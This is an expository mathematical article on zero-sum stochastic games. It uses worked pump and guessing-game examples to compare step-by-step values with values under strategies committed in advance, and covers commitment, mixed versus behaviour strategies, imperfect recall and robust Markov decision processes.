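# Order of moves in two-player stochastic games: step-by-step play compared with strategies fixed in advance

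## The game, the players' strategies and the value

A two-player zero-sum stochastic game is a mathematical model of a contest that proceeds in steps and depends partly on chance. At each step, the contest is in some state and the two players choose actions. One player then pays the other an amount that depends on the state and the actions, and the next state is drawn at random. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number describes the result. The controller wants that number to be high and the adversary wants it to be low. (The players are also called player 1 and player 2, Max and Min, or decision maker and nature.) The adversary need not be a person. For example, an engineer who does not know how bad conditions will get can treat them as an opponent and work out what the design guarantees in the worst case.

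The players may choose their actions one at a time as play unfolds, or each may fix complete instructions before play begins. The controller sometimes, but not always, does equally well under both arrangements. Determining when this happens requires exact definitions of the game, a strategy and the numbers to compare.

### A pump that runs for two rounds

One example is a pump that is either sound or worn. It starts sound and runs for two rounds. In each round, the controller sets the speed to slow or fast, then the adversary sees the speed and sets the load to light or heavy. The rewards and risks for a sound pump are as follows.

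| Speed | Load | Reward | Probability that the pump is worn next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | light | 3 | 0 |
| slow | heavy | 3 | 0 |
| fast | light | 5 | 0 |
| fast | heavy | 4 | 3/4 |

A worn pump earns 0 whatever anyone does, and stays worn. Rewards in the second round count half.

This small game has all the parts of the general one: a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions for each player, a reward $r(s,a,b)$ for state $s$, controller's action $a$ and adversary's action $b$, and a transition rule $p(s'\mid s,a,b)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, builds the standard model from the same parts. The one difference is that Renault's players choose simultaneously and learn each other's action only afterwards, whereas in the pump game the moves alternate and the adversary knows the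 speed when choosing the load. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2014), in *Ergodicity conditions for zero-sum games*, study alternating games, in which the second mover's rule is a function of the state and the action the first mover has just chosen.

Computer scientists often describe alternating play as a turn-based game, in which each state belongs to one player and only that player acts there. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* uses this description. The pump also fits it if we add "sound, running fast" and "sound, running slowly" as states belonging to the adversary and still discount once per round, not once per move.

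The factor of one half is the discount factor $\gamma$, which in general satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$. Counting rounds from 0, a reward in round $t$ enters the total with weight $\gamma^t$. Discounting is optional in a two-round game, but in an endless game it keeps the total finite when the rewards are bounded. If no reward exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the rewards from round $n$ onwards change the total by at most $\gamma^n M/(1-\gamma)$, and this bound tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

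Discounting can also be interpreted as a chance that play stops. If play stops after each round with probability $1-\gamma$ and pays nothing from then on, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted one. Lloyd Shapley's original stochastic games of 1953 had no discount factor, but had a positive probability of ending at every step, whatever the players did (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, derives the matching bound that the expected total cannot exceed $M/q$ if the stopping probability is at least $q$ in every round.

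Discounting conventions differ enough between sources to cause mistakes. Renault's tutorial multiplies the discounted sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. It writes $\lambda$ for $1-\gamma$ and calls $\lambda$ the discount factor, so a patient player has a small $\lambda$ in the tutorial and a $\gamma$ close to 1 here. The rescaling does not change which strategies are best or whether two values agree, because it multiplies every payoff by the same positive number.

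### Histories and strategies

A history is everything a player has observed up to the moment of choosing. At the start of round $t$ the controller of the pump knows

$$h_t=(s_0,a_0,b_0,\;s_1,a_1,b_1,\;\dots,\;s_t),$$

and the adversary, who moves second, knows $h_t$ and also $a_t$. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every history, including histories that the rule itself would never bring about. If the rule may give a probability distribution over actions, the strategy is randomised; if it always names one action, the strategy is deterministic.

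A fixed plan is a list of actions that ignores what happens during play, such as "run slowly, then run fast". "Run fast; if the load was heavy and the pump survived, run slowly, otherwise run fast again" is a strategy but not a fixed plan. The controller of the pump has only 4 deterministic fixed plans but $2^6=64$ deterministic strategies, because it chooses between two speeds at each of six histories. One is in the first round and five are in the second (after fast and heavy the pump may be sound or worn, and after each of the other three combinations it is sound). The adversary moves after the controller has chosen one of two speeds, so it faces twice as many histories and has $2^{12}=4096$ deterministic strategies.

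Some strategies use less of the history. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state and the round number. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state and uses the same rule in every round, such as "always run slowly" or "toss a coin for the speed each time". Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives practical reasons for wanting simple rules. A strategy that depends on the whole past may be hard to store and deploy, and a randomised one may be hard to explain to the people who must carry it out, for instance when the actions are medical treatments.

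Once the controller has a strategy $\sigma$ and the adversary a strategy $\tau$, only chance is left, and the two rules together with the transition rule fix the probability of every course of play. The expected payoff is

$$J(\sigma,\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\tau}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

If the controller always runs fast and the adversary always sets a heavy load, the first round yields 4, the pump is still sound with probability 1/4, and the expected payoff is $4+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot 4=4.5$.

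### The two committed values

With $J$ in hand, one can forget about rounds and states. What remains is a set $\Sigma$ of strategies for the controller, a set $T$ for the adversary, and a function that assigns a number to every pair. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, define a zero-sum game in general as just such a triple. Two numbers then suggest themselves:

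$$\underline V=\sup_{\sigma\in\Sigma}\,\inf_{\tau\in T}J(\sigma,\tau),\qquad \overline V=\inf_{\tau\in T}\,\sup_{\sigma\in\Sigma}J(\sigma,\tau).$$

Sup can be read as "maximum" and inf as "minimum"; the difference matters only when a player can get as close as desired to the best figure without reaching it. The first is the lower committed value, which is the most the controller can guarantee when it fixes a strategy and the adversary, knowing that strategy, picks the reply that is worst for the controller. The second is the upper committed value, which is the lowest ceiling the adversary can impose when it fixes a strategy first and the controller picks the best reply.

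Committing second can only help. Take any $\sigma_0\in\Sigma$ and $\tau_0\in T$. Then

$$\inf_{\tau}J(\sigma_0,\tau)\;\le\; J(\sigma_0,\tau_0)\;\le\;\sup_{\sigma}J(\sigma,\tau_0).$$

The left end does not involve $\tau_0$ and the right end does not involve $\sigma_0$, so taking the supremum over $\sigma_0$ on the left and the infimum over $\tau_0$ on the right gives $\underline V\le\overline V$. The same argument works for any two non-empty sets and any function on pairs of their elements, so it also covers endless games as long as $J$ is well defined.

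The inequality $\underline V\le\overline V$ is often enough to finish a small calculation. Suppose the controller of the pump commits to running slowly and then fast. The first round yields 3, the pump is certain to remain sound, and the second round yields at least 4, which counts as 2. This guarantees the controller at least 5, so $\underline V\ge 5$. Now suppose the adversary commits to a heavy load throughout. A controller who starts slowly gets at most $3+2=5$, and one who starts fast gets at most $4+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot4=4.5$. A randomised strategy gives an average of such totals, so it also gets at most 5. Hence $\overline V\le5$, and since $\underline V\le\overline V$, both equal 5.

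A player who commits to a strategy can still react to the opponent during play, since a strategy may contain any number of reactions. The order of commitment changes what a player knows about the future. A player who commits second knows how the opponent would act in every later situation, whereas a player who chooses step by step knows only what has already happened. In some games this extra knowledge is a considerable advantage.

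### The step-by-step value

The other way to value a game is to write down the players' choices in the order in which they occur, each as a maximum or a minimum, with an average wherever chance moves. For two rounds with alternating moves this gives

$$W(s_0)=\max_{a_0}\min_{b_0}\Big[r(s_0,a_0,b_0)+\gamma\sum_{s_1}p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0,b_0)\,\max_{a_1}\min_{b_1}r(s_1,a_1,b_1)\Big].$$

This nested number is the step-by-step value, which we compute from the inside out, starting with the last round. In that round a sound pump is worth 4, because running fast earns at least 4 and running slowly earns 3; a worn pump is worth 0. In the first round, running slowly gives $3+\tfrac12\cdot4=5$ under either load. Running fast gives $5+\tfrac12\cdot4=7$ under a light load and $4+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14\cdot4=4.5$ under a heavy one, so the adversary will choose the heavy load. Running slowly is therefore better,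 and $W=5$, the same as the two committed values.

Each maximum and minimum in this formula is over two actions, not over strategies, and the whole calculation takes a few lines. Computing the committed values requires optimizing over pairs of strategies, and even this toy game has $64\times4096=262{,}144$ pairs of deterministic strategies. Whether the two calculations agree matters in practice because the controller wants a guarantee about strategies, but working backwards is usually the only feasible calculation for a long game.

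When both players move at once, possibly at random, we must also decide whether to write the controller's or the adversary's choice of distribution first within each round of the formula. The two orders might give different numbers.

### Two separate equalities

Determining when $\underline V$, $\overline V$ and $W$ are equal involves two equalities, which need different arguments and can each fail while the other holds. The first is between the lower and upper committed values, and it means that it doesn't matter who commits first. The second is between the committed values and the step-by-step value, and it means that choosing a whole strategy at the start achieves the same as choosing afresh at each history.

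Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, uses rock-paper-scissors to ask whether it is better to go first or second. The payoff is 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. If the players may use only deterministic strategies, whoever commits first loses, so $\underline V=-1$ and $\overline V=1$. With a single round, choosing a strategy is the same as choosing an action, so the nested expression with the controller first also equals $-1$, the lower committed value. The gap between $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ therefore comes entirely from who goes first. If the players may randomise, the gap closes, because either player can make the expected payoff 0 against any reply by playing each action with probability 1/3.

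The pump gives the opposite case. Suppose the speed switch has no clock and no memory, so that the controller must use a stationary strategy: in a sound pump, run fast with the same probability $x$ in both rounds. The adversary may still use any strategy. Against such a controller a heavy load is always a worst reply, since it lowers the reward of a fast pump and wears it out, and makes no difference to a slow one. The second round is then worth $4x+3(1-x)=3+x$ if the pump is sound, and the whole game is worth

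$$x\Big(4+\frac{3+x}{8}\Big)+(1-x)\Big(3+\frac{3+x}{2}\Big)=\frac92+\frac38\,x(1-x).$$

The best choice is $x=\tfrac12$, which gives $\underline V=147/32\approx4.59$. If the adversary commits first, to a heavy load throughout, the controller faces the same expression and again gets at most $147/32$. So $\overline V=\underline V$, and the order of commitment does not matter. The nested expression still gives 5 because there the controller can run slowly in the first round and fast in the second, which no stationary strategy does.

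Redefining the states fixes the problem in this case. Grand-Clément points out that one can model a game of fixed length with a separate copy of the states for each round, and that stationary strategies in that model correspond to Markov strategies in the original. Once "sound in round 0" and "sound in round 1" are different states, a stationary rule may treat them differently, and the controller recovers the full 5. Whether the step-by-step value is the right one therefore depends not only on the listed states, rewards and probabilities but also on which strategies the players may use, and hence on what counts as a state.

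### Where the question arose

The idea of committing to a whole strategy goes back to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on parlour games, by which he meant anything from roulette to chess. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, reconstructs how he simplified these games. He started with a game as a series of events, some decided by chance and others by players with partial information about earlier events. He then defined a strategy as a complete plan for every possible situation. Because the plan already included every reaction to information, each player made only one choice, without knowing the other players' plans or any chance outcome. This let him merge the chance events into a single draw and replace its result with an expected payoff. For two players, the expected payoff was a function of their two strategies, and he proved that the two numbers above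 are equal when the players may randomise over their strategies (the minimax theorem).

Von Neumann went from moves to strategies. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, calculates the value state by state. The value of a state is the value of a one-round game whose payoffs combine the immediate reward with the values of the states that may follow. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game. If only one player has real choices, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single person making decisions when outcomes depend partly on chance.

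Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, brought an adversary back into that one-person model. They considered a decision maker who does not know the transition probabilities exactly, and gave a game-theoretic max-min formulation alongside a Bayesian one. Such problems are now called robust Markov decision processes, and according to Grand-Clément they have been an active field since the mid-2000s. He writes the problem as a lower committed value, $\sup_\pi\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)$, where $\pi$ is the controller's strategy, $P$ a transition rule from a given set $\mathcal P$, and $R$ the expected discounted reward. Both players choose before play starts, but the controller's strategy may react to everything that happens, while the adversary's transition rule stays fixed. A nested calculation in which the adversary chooses again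 at every step describes a different and possibly stronger opponent.

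## Writing down who sees what, and what "committing in advance" means

The pump's step-by-step value has a minimum over loads inside a maximum over speeds because the adversary sees the speed before setting the load. If the adversary had to set the load without seeing the speed, the game would be different, even with the same rewards and probabilities. It is easy to lose track of who sees what when turning a description into a formula, so the first task is to write it down. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, calls this the time and information structure of a game, or "who moves when knowing what".

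### A timetable for one step

For each choice in a step, we record who makes it, what that player has seen by then, and whether the player can still change it. Round $t$ of the pump game looks like this.

| Who chooses | What | Having seen | Open to revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | speed $a_t$ | all earlier states, speeds and loads, and the current state | not in this round; free choice in the next |
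| Adversary | load $b_t$ | all of that, and the speed $a_t$ | not in this round; free choice in the next |
| Chance | next state $s_{t+1}$ | (the probabilities depend on $s_t$, $a_t$, $b_t$) | no; both players then see the result |

The "having seen" column determines what a strategy may depend on: here $h_t$ for the controller and $(h_t,a_t)$ for the adversary.

Sources differ on who goes first. In the alternating games of *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Lee, 2023), the maximising player acts first, and the minimising player has the advantage of seeing that action. In *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (Akian, Cochet-Terrasson and colleagues, 2018), the minimising player acts first, so the recursion has the minimum outside and the maximum inside. Combining the order of play from one paper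 with the recursion from the other gives the advantage to the wrong player.

With simultaneous moves, the only change to the table is that the adversary no longer sees $a_t$ before choosing. In *Commutative Stochastic Games* (Venel, 2018), both players observe the pair of actions and the new state before the next step. "Simultaneous" refers to what the players know when they choose, so two players who act an hour apart still move simultaneously if the later one cannot find out what the earlier one did.

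In a robust Markov decision process the adversary chooses transition probabilities, and its place in the order of moves is less obvious. Grand-Clément distinguishes three positions for an adversary who may choose again at every step: after seeing the current state and the controller's action, after seeing the state but before the action, and before seeing either. An adversary with more information can still use every strategy it had before, so the controller's guarantee can only fall or stay the same.

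Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where it matters what the adversary can react to. A shop's stock tomorrow depends on its stock today, the quantity it orders and a random demand. They argue that an adversary who picks the distribution of demand should be able to react to the stock but not to the order. Otherwise the adversary can answer a large order with low demand and a small order with high demand, and the shop ends up preparing for the implausible case where demand depends on how much it ordered.

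A strategy's list of inputs may not be enough to show who sees what, because the constraints on the strategy matter too. Wang and colleagues formally include the controller's current action among the inputs to the adversary's rule in all their models, since the next state depends on it. In the shop example, the adversary cannot exploit the order because a constraint ties together its choices for different orders.

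### The guessing game

A game with one round and no chance events shows how much a single entry in the timetable can matter. The adversary and the controller each pick 1 or 2. The controller gets 10 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise.

If the adversary picks first and the controller sees the number, the controller copies it and gets 10. If the controller picks first and the adversary sees the number, the adversary picks the other one and the controller gets 0. Tossing a coin doesn't help a controller who moves first, because the adversary sees the number that comes up.

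Now suppose neither player sees the other's number. If the controller picks 1 with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $10p$ when the adversary picks 1 and $10(1-p)$ when the adversary picks 2. The smaller of these is at most 5, and equals 5 when $p=\tfrac12$. The adversary can keep the controller's expected payoff at 5 by picking each number with equal probability. If $u(a,b)$ is the payoff when the controller picks $a$ and the adversary picks $b$, the three cases are as follows.

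| Timetable | Expression | Controller secures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary picks, controller looks and picks | $\min_b\max_a u(a,b)$ | 10 |
| Controller picks, adversary looks and picks | $\max_a\min_b u(a,b)$ | 0 |
| Both pick without looking, and may randomise | $\max_p\min_b\,[\,p\,u(1,b)+(1-p)\,u(2,b)\,]$ | 5 |

This is matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 10 instead of $-1$ and $1$. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) adds that a player who must visibly commit to heads or tails cannot do better by promising the opponent payments that depend on the outcome.

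Suppose the controller moves second, as in the earlier case, but must fix its strategy before the game starts. Its strategy specifies a reply to each possible number, so fixing it in advance does not turn the controller into the first mover, who would get 0. The controller has four deterministic strategies of this kind.

| Controller's strategy | Adversary picks 1 | Adversary picks 2 | Worst case |
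|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Copy the adversary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick the other number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying secures 10 even if the adversary has read the strategy in advance. In symbols, with $f$ ranging over all functions from the adversary's number to the controller's,

$$\max_f\min_b u(f(b),b)=10=\min_b\max_a u(a,b),\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad \max_a\min_b u(a,b)=0.$$

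Moving the maximum to the front doesn't change the value as long as the maximum is then taken over functions of $b$ rather than single numbers. The next section proves that the same method works in longer alternating games.

### Fixing a strategy in secret

In a description of a model, "the player commits in advance" can mean any of four things: the player fixes a full strategy in secret, fixes a full strategy that the opponent sees, fixes a plan that ignores what happens, or fixes one rule for all steps.

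Fixing a full strategy in secret changes nothing for a player with a good memory. If a controller decides each speed on the spot and never randomises, the choices it would make at every history form a strategy. It could have fixed that strategy in secret beforehand and followed it, and the adversary would have seen the same speeds. The controller also loses nothing by giving up the right to revise. If another continuation were better after some history, against the same opponent, the controller could have included it in the strategy from the start.

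A player can randomise in two ways. It can randomise separately at each history it reaches, which is called a behaviour strategy, or it can draw one complete deterministic strategy at random before play and follow it to the end, which is called a mixed strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equally powerful for a player with perfect recall, meaning one that remembers, at every choice, everything it has seen and done. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states the theorem this way: for every mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives the same probability distribution over final outcomes, whatever strategies the other players use.

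The proof for a finite game is short. Let $\mu$ be the player's probability distribution over deterministic strategies. For a history $h$ at which the player must choose, let $C(h)$ be the set of deterministic strategies that agree with all the choices the player made on the way to $h$. At $h$, the behaviour strategy picks action $a$ with probability

$$\beta(a\mid h)=\frac{\mu\{\sigma\in C(h):\sigma(h)=a\}}{\mu(C(h))},$$

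or in any way at all if the denominator is 0. This is the chance that the drawn strategy picks $a$, given that it has led the player this far.

If the player chooses $a_1,\dots,a_n$ at histories $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the strategies in $C(h_k)$ that pick $a_k$ are exactly those in $C(h_{k+1})$. So in the product $\beta(a_1\mid h_1)\cdots\beta(a_n\mid h_n)$, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability under $\mu$ of drawing a strategy that makes all $n$ choices. (If a denominator is 0, an earlier factor is 0 too, and both probabilities are 0.) The opponent and chance contribute the same factors under $\beta$ and $\mu$, so every course of play has the same probability under both. Conversely, a player can make the random choices for all histories before play and write down the results, which amounts to drawing a deterministic strategy.

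For example, suppose the controller of the pump draws "slow, then fast" or "fast, then slow" with probability 1/2 each. Under the matching behaviour strategy, the controller tosses a fair coin in the first round to choose the speed, then switches to the other speed in the second round with probability 1.

The proof uses perfect recall when it lets $\beta$ depend on $C(h)$, because a player who has forgotten its earlier choices cannot work out which strategies agree with them. A player with perfect recall may still not observe what an opponent or chance did. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) distinguishes this from losing information the player once had.

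### When a player forgets

In a variant of the guessing game, neither player sees the other's choice, and the controller must write its number down twice. It gets 10 only if both written numbers equal the adversary's. A controller that remembers the first number can secure 5 on average by tossing a coin and writing the result both times.

Suppose instead the controller knows it is writing for the second time but has forgotten what it wrote. If it writes 1 with probability $p$ the first time and $q$ the second time, its expected payoff is $10pq$ or $10(1-p)(1-q)$, depending on the adversary's number. The product of these payoffs is $100\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)\le 100/16$, so the smaller is at most 2.5. Drawing "1 both times" or "2 both times" before the game would still guarantee an expected payoff of 5. As *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) explains, a draw at the start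 gives the player hidden information that it can later use to coordinate actions in situations it cannot tell apart.

*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) objects that a controller that can't remember a number shouldn't be able to remember which strategy it drew, and treats behaviour strategies as the natural choice for forgetful players. I think the answer depends on the application, because a machine with no working memory may still run a program that someone drew at random before installing it. The timetable should therefore show whether a player's later moves can depend on a draw made at the start of the game.

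Forgetting can also favour tossing coins along the way. In a well-known one-player problem, an absent-minded driver passes two junctions that look the same and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Exiting at the first pays 0, exiting at the second pays 4, and driving on past both pays 1, in the version that *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) describes. The driver's only deterministic strategies are "exit" and "continue", which pay 0 and 1, so drawing one of them at the start gives at most 1. If he instead continues with probability $x$ at each junction, he expects

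$$4x(1-x)+x^2,$$

which is largest at $x=\tfrac23$, where it equals $\tfrac43$. A driver who could tell the junctions apart would get 4.

So drawing a strategy at the start is better in the writing game and worse for the driver. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) notes that mixed and behaviour strategies are not comparable without perfect recall. A model with a forgetful player must therefore state when the player may randomise.

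### Fixing a strategy that the opponent sees

Economists often treat visible commitment as an advantage. Conitzer gives a small game in which one player's first action is better than its second whatever the opponent does, and simultaneous play gives that player a payoff of 1. If the player visibly binds itself to the second action, the opponent's best reply changes and the player gets 2. By committing to suitable probabilities for the two actions, it can get an expected payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes. The commitment has to be irrevocable, because a player that merely announced the second action would gain by switching to the first, and the opponent would expect this.

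That game is not zero-sum, and its players share some interests. In a zero-sum game, revealing a strategy can never help, because the opponent uses the information against the player who revealed it, but it may not hurt either. In the simultaneous guessing game, a controller who announces "I shall toss a fair coin" still secures 5. More generally, each player can reveal its best strategy without loss if the two committed values are equal, as von Neumann's theorem ensures for finite games with randomisation. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) finds that this property fails in several classes of games that generalise zero-sum games.

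The value of a game can depend on whether the opponent sees the probabilities or the result of the draw. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomising over which deterministic strategy to commit to, because in the second case the opponent sees the outcome before replying. In the guessing game, the value is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. The phrase "the adversary knows the controller's strategy" is ambiguous between the two cases. In the definition of the lower committed value, it means that the adversary knows the probabilities.

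A worst-case guarantee is the same whether or not anyone reads the strategy. The shop's controller wants a figure that holds for every demand the model allows, even though it does not believe that demand is chosen with knowledge of its ordering rule. The worst of these demands is the one an informed opponent would choose.

### Fixing a plan, or one rule for all steps

A player with a fixed plan cannot react to what happens during play. In the guessing game with the controller moving second, a plan is just a number, so the guarantee drops from 10 to 0, or to 5 if the controller draws the number at random and the adversary does not see the result. However, a fixed plan does not always lower the guarantee. The pump's controller secured its full 5 with the plan "slow, then fast", because after a slow first round it has nothing to react to.

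A stationary strategy uses one rule for all steps. This restriction kept the pump's controller from getting the full 5, and it also applies to the absent-minded driver, who must use the same rule at both junctions. In a small example by Grand-Clément, where the adversary chooses before seeing the state, a controller with one rule for all steps secures 3/10, while one that may use a different rule at the first step secures 5/16.

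The same restriction on the adversary helps the controller. In a two-round version of the simultaneous guessing game, the payoffs are added and both players see the numbers after each round. An adversary who chooses separately in each round can limit the controller to an expected total of $5+5=10$. If the adversary has to use the same number in both rounds, the controller can toss a coin in the first round and copy the adversary's number in the second, for an expected total of $5+10=15$. A later section covers such adversaries.

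It follows that one has to record commitments separately for each player, as Wang and colleagues do.

### From a description to a timetable

The following checks turn a verbal description into a timetable. The shop serves as the example.

1. List the choices in one step in order, including chance. The shop orders, the adversary picks a distribution of demand, and chance draws the demand.
2. Next to each choice, write what the player has seen. The word "then" gives only the order in time, so look for "after observing" or "in response to". If the description leaves this open, decide from the application. Wang and colleagues contrast the shop with a self-driving car at a junction, where turning left and turning right lead to different surroundings and the adversary may reasonably choose separately for each.
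3. Check each player's memory by making sure that every entry contains the same player's earlier observations and actions. "Has forgotten" and "cannot tell the difference between" are signs of imperfect recall. Not seeing the full state is a separate matter, which has its own section below.
4. Wherever a player may randomise, write down when it makes the draw and who sees the result. The shop's competitor may know that it orders at random without knowing today's order.
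5. Replace "commits", "fixes" and "chooses in advance" with the thing the player fixes (a full strategy, a plan or one rule), who sees it, and how long it binds.
6. Decide whether the adversary's choice carries over to the next step. If demand follows one unknown distribution for each level of stock, the adversary keeps one rule. If unrecorded influences such as a local festival make demand appear to depend on the past, Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary who can use the history.
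7. Only now write the formula. For the step-by-step value, put the maxima, minima and averages in the order of the rows. For the committed values, make each strategy a function of everything in its player's "having seen" entry, and of nothing else.

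## Alternating moves: replacing later choices by strategies chosen at the start

When the controller moved second in the guessing game, it secured 10 whether it chose its number on the spot or fixed a reply to each number beforehand. More generally, if payoffs are bounded, the step-by-step value equals both the lower and upper committed values in any game of finite length where the players move one at a time and see everything that has happened. The payoff function need not have any particular shape, and neither player needs to randomise.

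The proof combines two rules for rearranging formulas. The reply law moves a player's choice in front of the opponent's choice, and the averaging law moves it in front of a chance event. In both cases, the single choice becomes a function that gives a choice for each opponent's move or chance outcome the player might see.

### The reply law

Suppose the adversary picks $b$ from a set $B$, and the controller sees $b$ and picks $c$ from a set $C$. The payoff $f(b,c)$ is bounded. Then

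$$\inf_{b\in B}\,\sup_{c\in C} f(b,c)\;=\;\sup_{g:B\to C}\,\inf_{b\in B} f(b,g(b)),$$

where $g$ ranges over all functions from $B$ to $C$.

To see that the right side is no larger than the left, take any function $g$. For every $b$ we have $f(b,g(b))\le\sup_c f(b,c)$, because $g(b)$ is one of the choices on the right. Taking the infimum over $b$ on both sides gives

$$\inf_b f(b,g(b))\le\inf_b\sup_c f(b,c).$$

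This holds for every $g$, so it also holds for the supremum over $g$.

For the other direction, fix $\varepsilon>0$. The controller may have no best reply to $b$, but it always has one that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum. Choose such a reply for each $b$ and call it $g_\varepsilon(b)$. Then

$$\inf_b f(b,g_\varepsilon(b))\;\ge\;\inf_b\sup_c f(b,c)-\varepsilon,$$

so the right side of the law is at least the left side minus $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the two sides are equal. If $C$ is finite, best replies exist and we can take $\varepsilon=0$.

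Applying the law to $-f$ gives its mirror image, for a controller who picks $b$ and an adversary who replies with $c$:

$$\sup_{b\in B}\,\inf_{c\in C} f(b,c)\;=\;\inf_{g:B\to C}\,\sup_{b\in B} f(b,g(b)).$$

Order theorists know this pair of identities as complete distributivity.

### The averaging law

Now let chance pick an outcome $\omega$ with probability $p(\omega)$, from a finite or countable set, before the controller sees it and picks $c$. Then

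$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,\sup_{c} f(\omega,c)\;=\;\sup_{g}\,\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,f(\omega,g(\omega)).$$

The proof is almost the same. No function $g$ can give a value above the supremum at any outcome, so none can give a higher value on average. Conversely, a function that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum at every outcome also comes within $\varepsilon$ on average. The version with infima in place of suprema again follows by changing the sign of $f$. In stochastic optimization, this law is called the interchangeability principle.

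Suppose a fair coin picks the number in the guessing game. A controller that sees the result gets 10 every time by copying it, and it could have fixed that rule in advance. If it has to name one number before the toss, it gets 5 on average, even if it randomises.

### Complete families

Both proofs build $g_\varepsilon$ by choosing a reply separately in each case, and then assume the controller may use $g_\varepsilon$. If the controller's set of strategies is restricted, it may not contain $g_\varepsilon$.

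Let $\Sigma$ be a set of strategies for one player, and let $A(h)$ be the set of choices that strategies in $\Sigma$ prescribe at history $h$. We call $\Sigma$ a complete family if it contains every strategy formed by picking an element of $A(h)$ separately at each $h$. For example, the set of all functions from $B$ to $C$ is complete. The set containing only "always pick 1" and "always pick 2" is incomplete because it allows either number as a reply to each of the adversary's numbers but lacks the strategy that copies the adversary's number.

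If the family of strategies is incomplete, the reply law fails for some payoff. Suppose $G$ is a set of functions that lacks $g_0$, although $g_0(b)$ is an allowed reply to every $b$. Let the payoff be 1 if the controller replies with $g_0(b)$ and 0 otherwise. A controller that chooses step by step gets 1. Every function in $G$ differs from $g_0$ for at least one $b$, and the adversary will pick that $b$, so the controller gets 0 with any strategy from $G$. If $b$ is instead random, with finitely many outcomes of positive probability, the averaging law also fails for this payoff. Every function in $G$ gets 0 on at least one outcome, so its average is at most 1 minus the smallest probability.

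With infinitely many outcomes, the averaging law can hold where the reply law fails. Suppose the outcomes are $1,2,3,\dots$, the payoff is the controller's reply of 0 or 1, and $G$ consists of the functions that equal 1 for only finitely many outcomes. If the adversary picks the outcome, it can always pick one where the reply is 0, so the controller can guarantee only 0. If chance picks the outcome, the controller can reply 1 to the first $n$ outcomes, and its average payoff tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

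This family is stable under pasting, a weaker property than completeness. If two functions belong to it, so does any function that follows one of them on some outcomes and the other on the rest. When there are only finitely many histories, repeated pasting produces every combination of allowed choices, so the two properties are equivalent.

Rockafellar and Wets use a related notion, decomposability, in their textbook theorem on the averaging law, which Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021) restate in *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*. A set of measurable functions is decomposable if replacing a member's values on any set of finite measure by those of any bounded measurable function always gives a member of the set. For such a set, the infimum of the integral equals the integral of the pointwise infimum, provided that the integrand satisfies a regularity condition called normality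 and its positive part has a finite integral for at least one member. If the common value is not $-\infty$, a member minimises the integral exactly when it makes a best choice at almost every outcome.

Papers on robust Markov decision processes call the corresponding property of a set of transition rules rectangularity. However, the adversary's strategies may form a complete family even when the set of transition rules is not rectangular. In one model in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023), the adversary chooses a whole transition rule at each stage, and the choice can depend in any way on the current state and the past. Li and Shapiro derive step-by-step equations for this game without requiring rectangularity. Rectangularity becomes important when they compare the game with a static model, in which the adversary fixes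 its transition rules in advance.

### Combining the laws by backward induction

Consider a game with at most $N$ moves, including chance moves. At each history $h$, the controller, the adversary or chance moves, and both players see the result. To avoid tracking rewards during play, let the final payoff be the sum of the discounted rewards. Let each player have a complete family of deterministic strategies, such as the set of all deterministic strategies.

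For each history $h$, suppose play starts from there, and write $J_h(\sigma,\tau)$ for the expected total when the players use $\sigma$ and $\tau$ from $h$ onwards. Let

$$L(h)=\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau J_h(\sigma,\tau),\qquad U(h)=\inf_\tau\sup_\sigma J_h(\sigma,\tau),$$

and let $W(h)$ be the step-by-step value from $h$. We obtain $W(h)$ by taking the supremum of $W$ over the next positions if the controller moves at $h$, the infimum if the adversary moves, and the average if chance moves.

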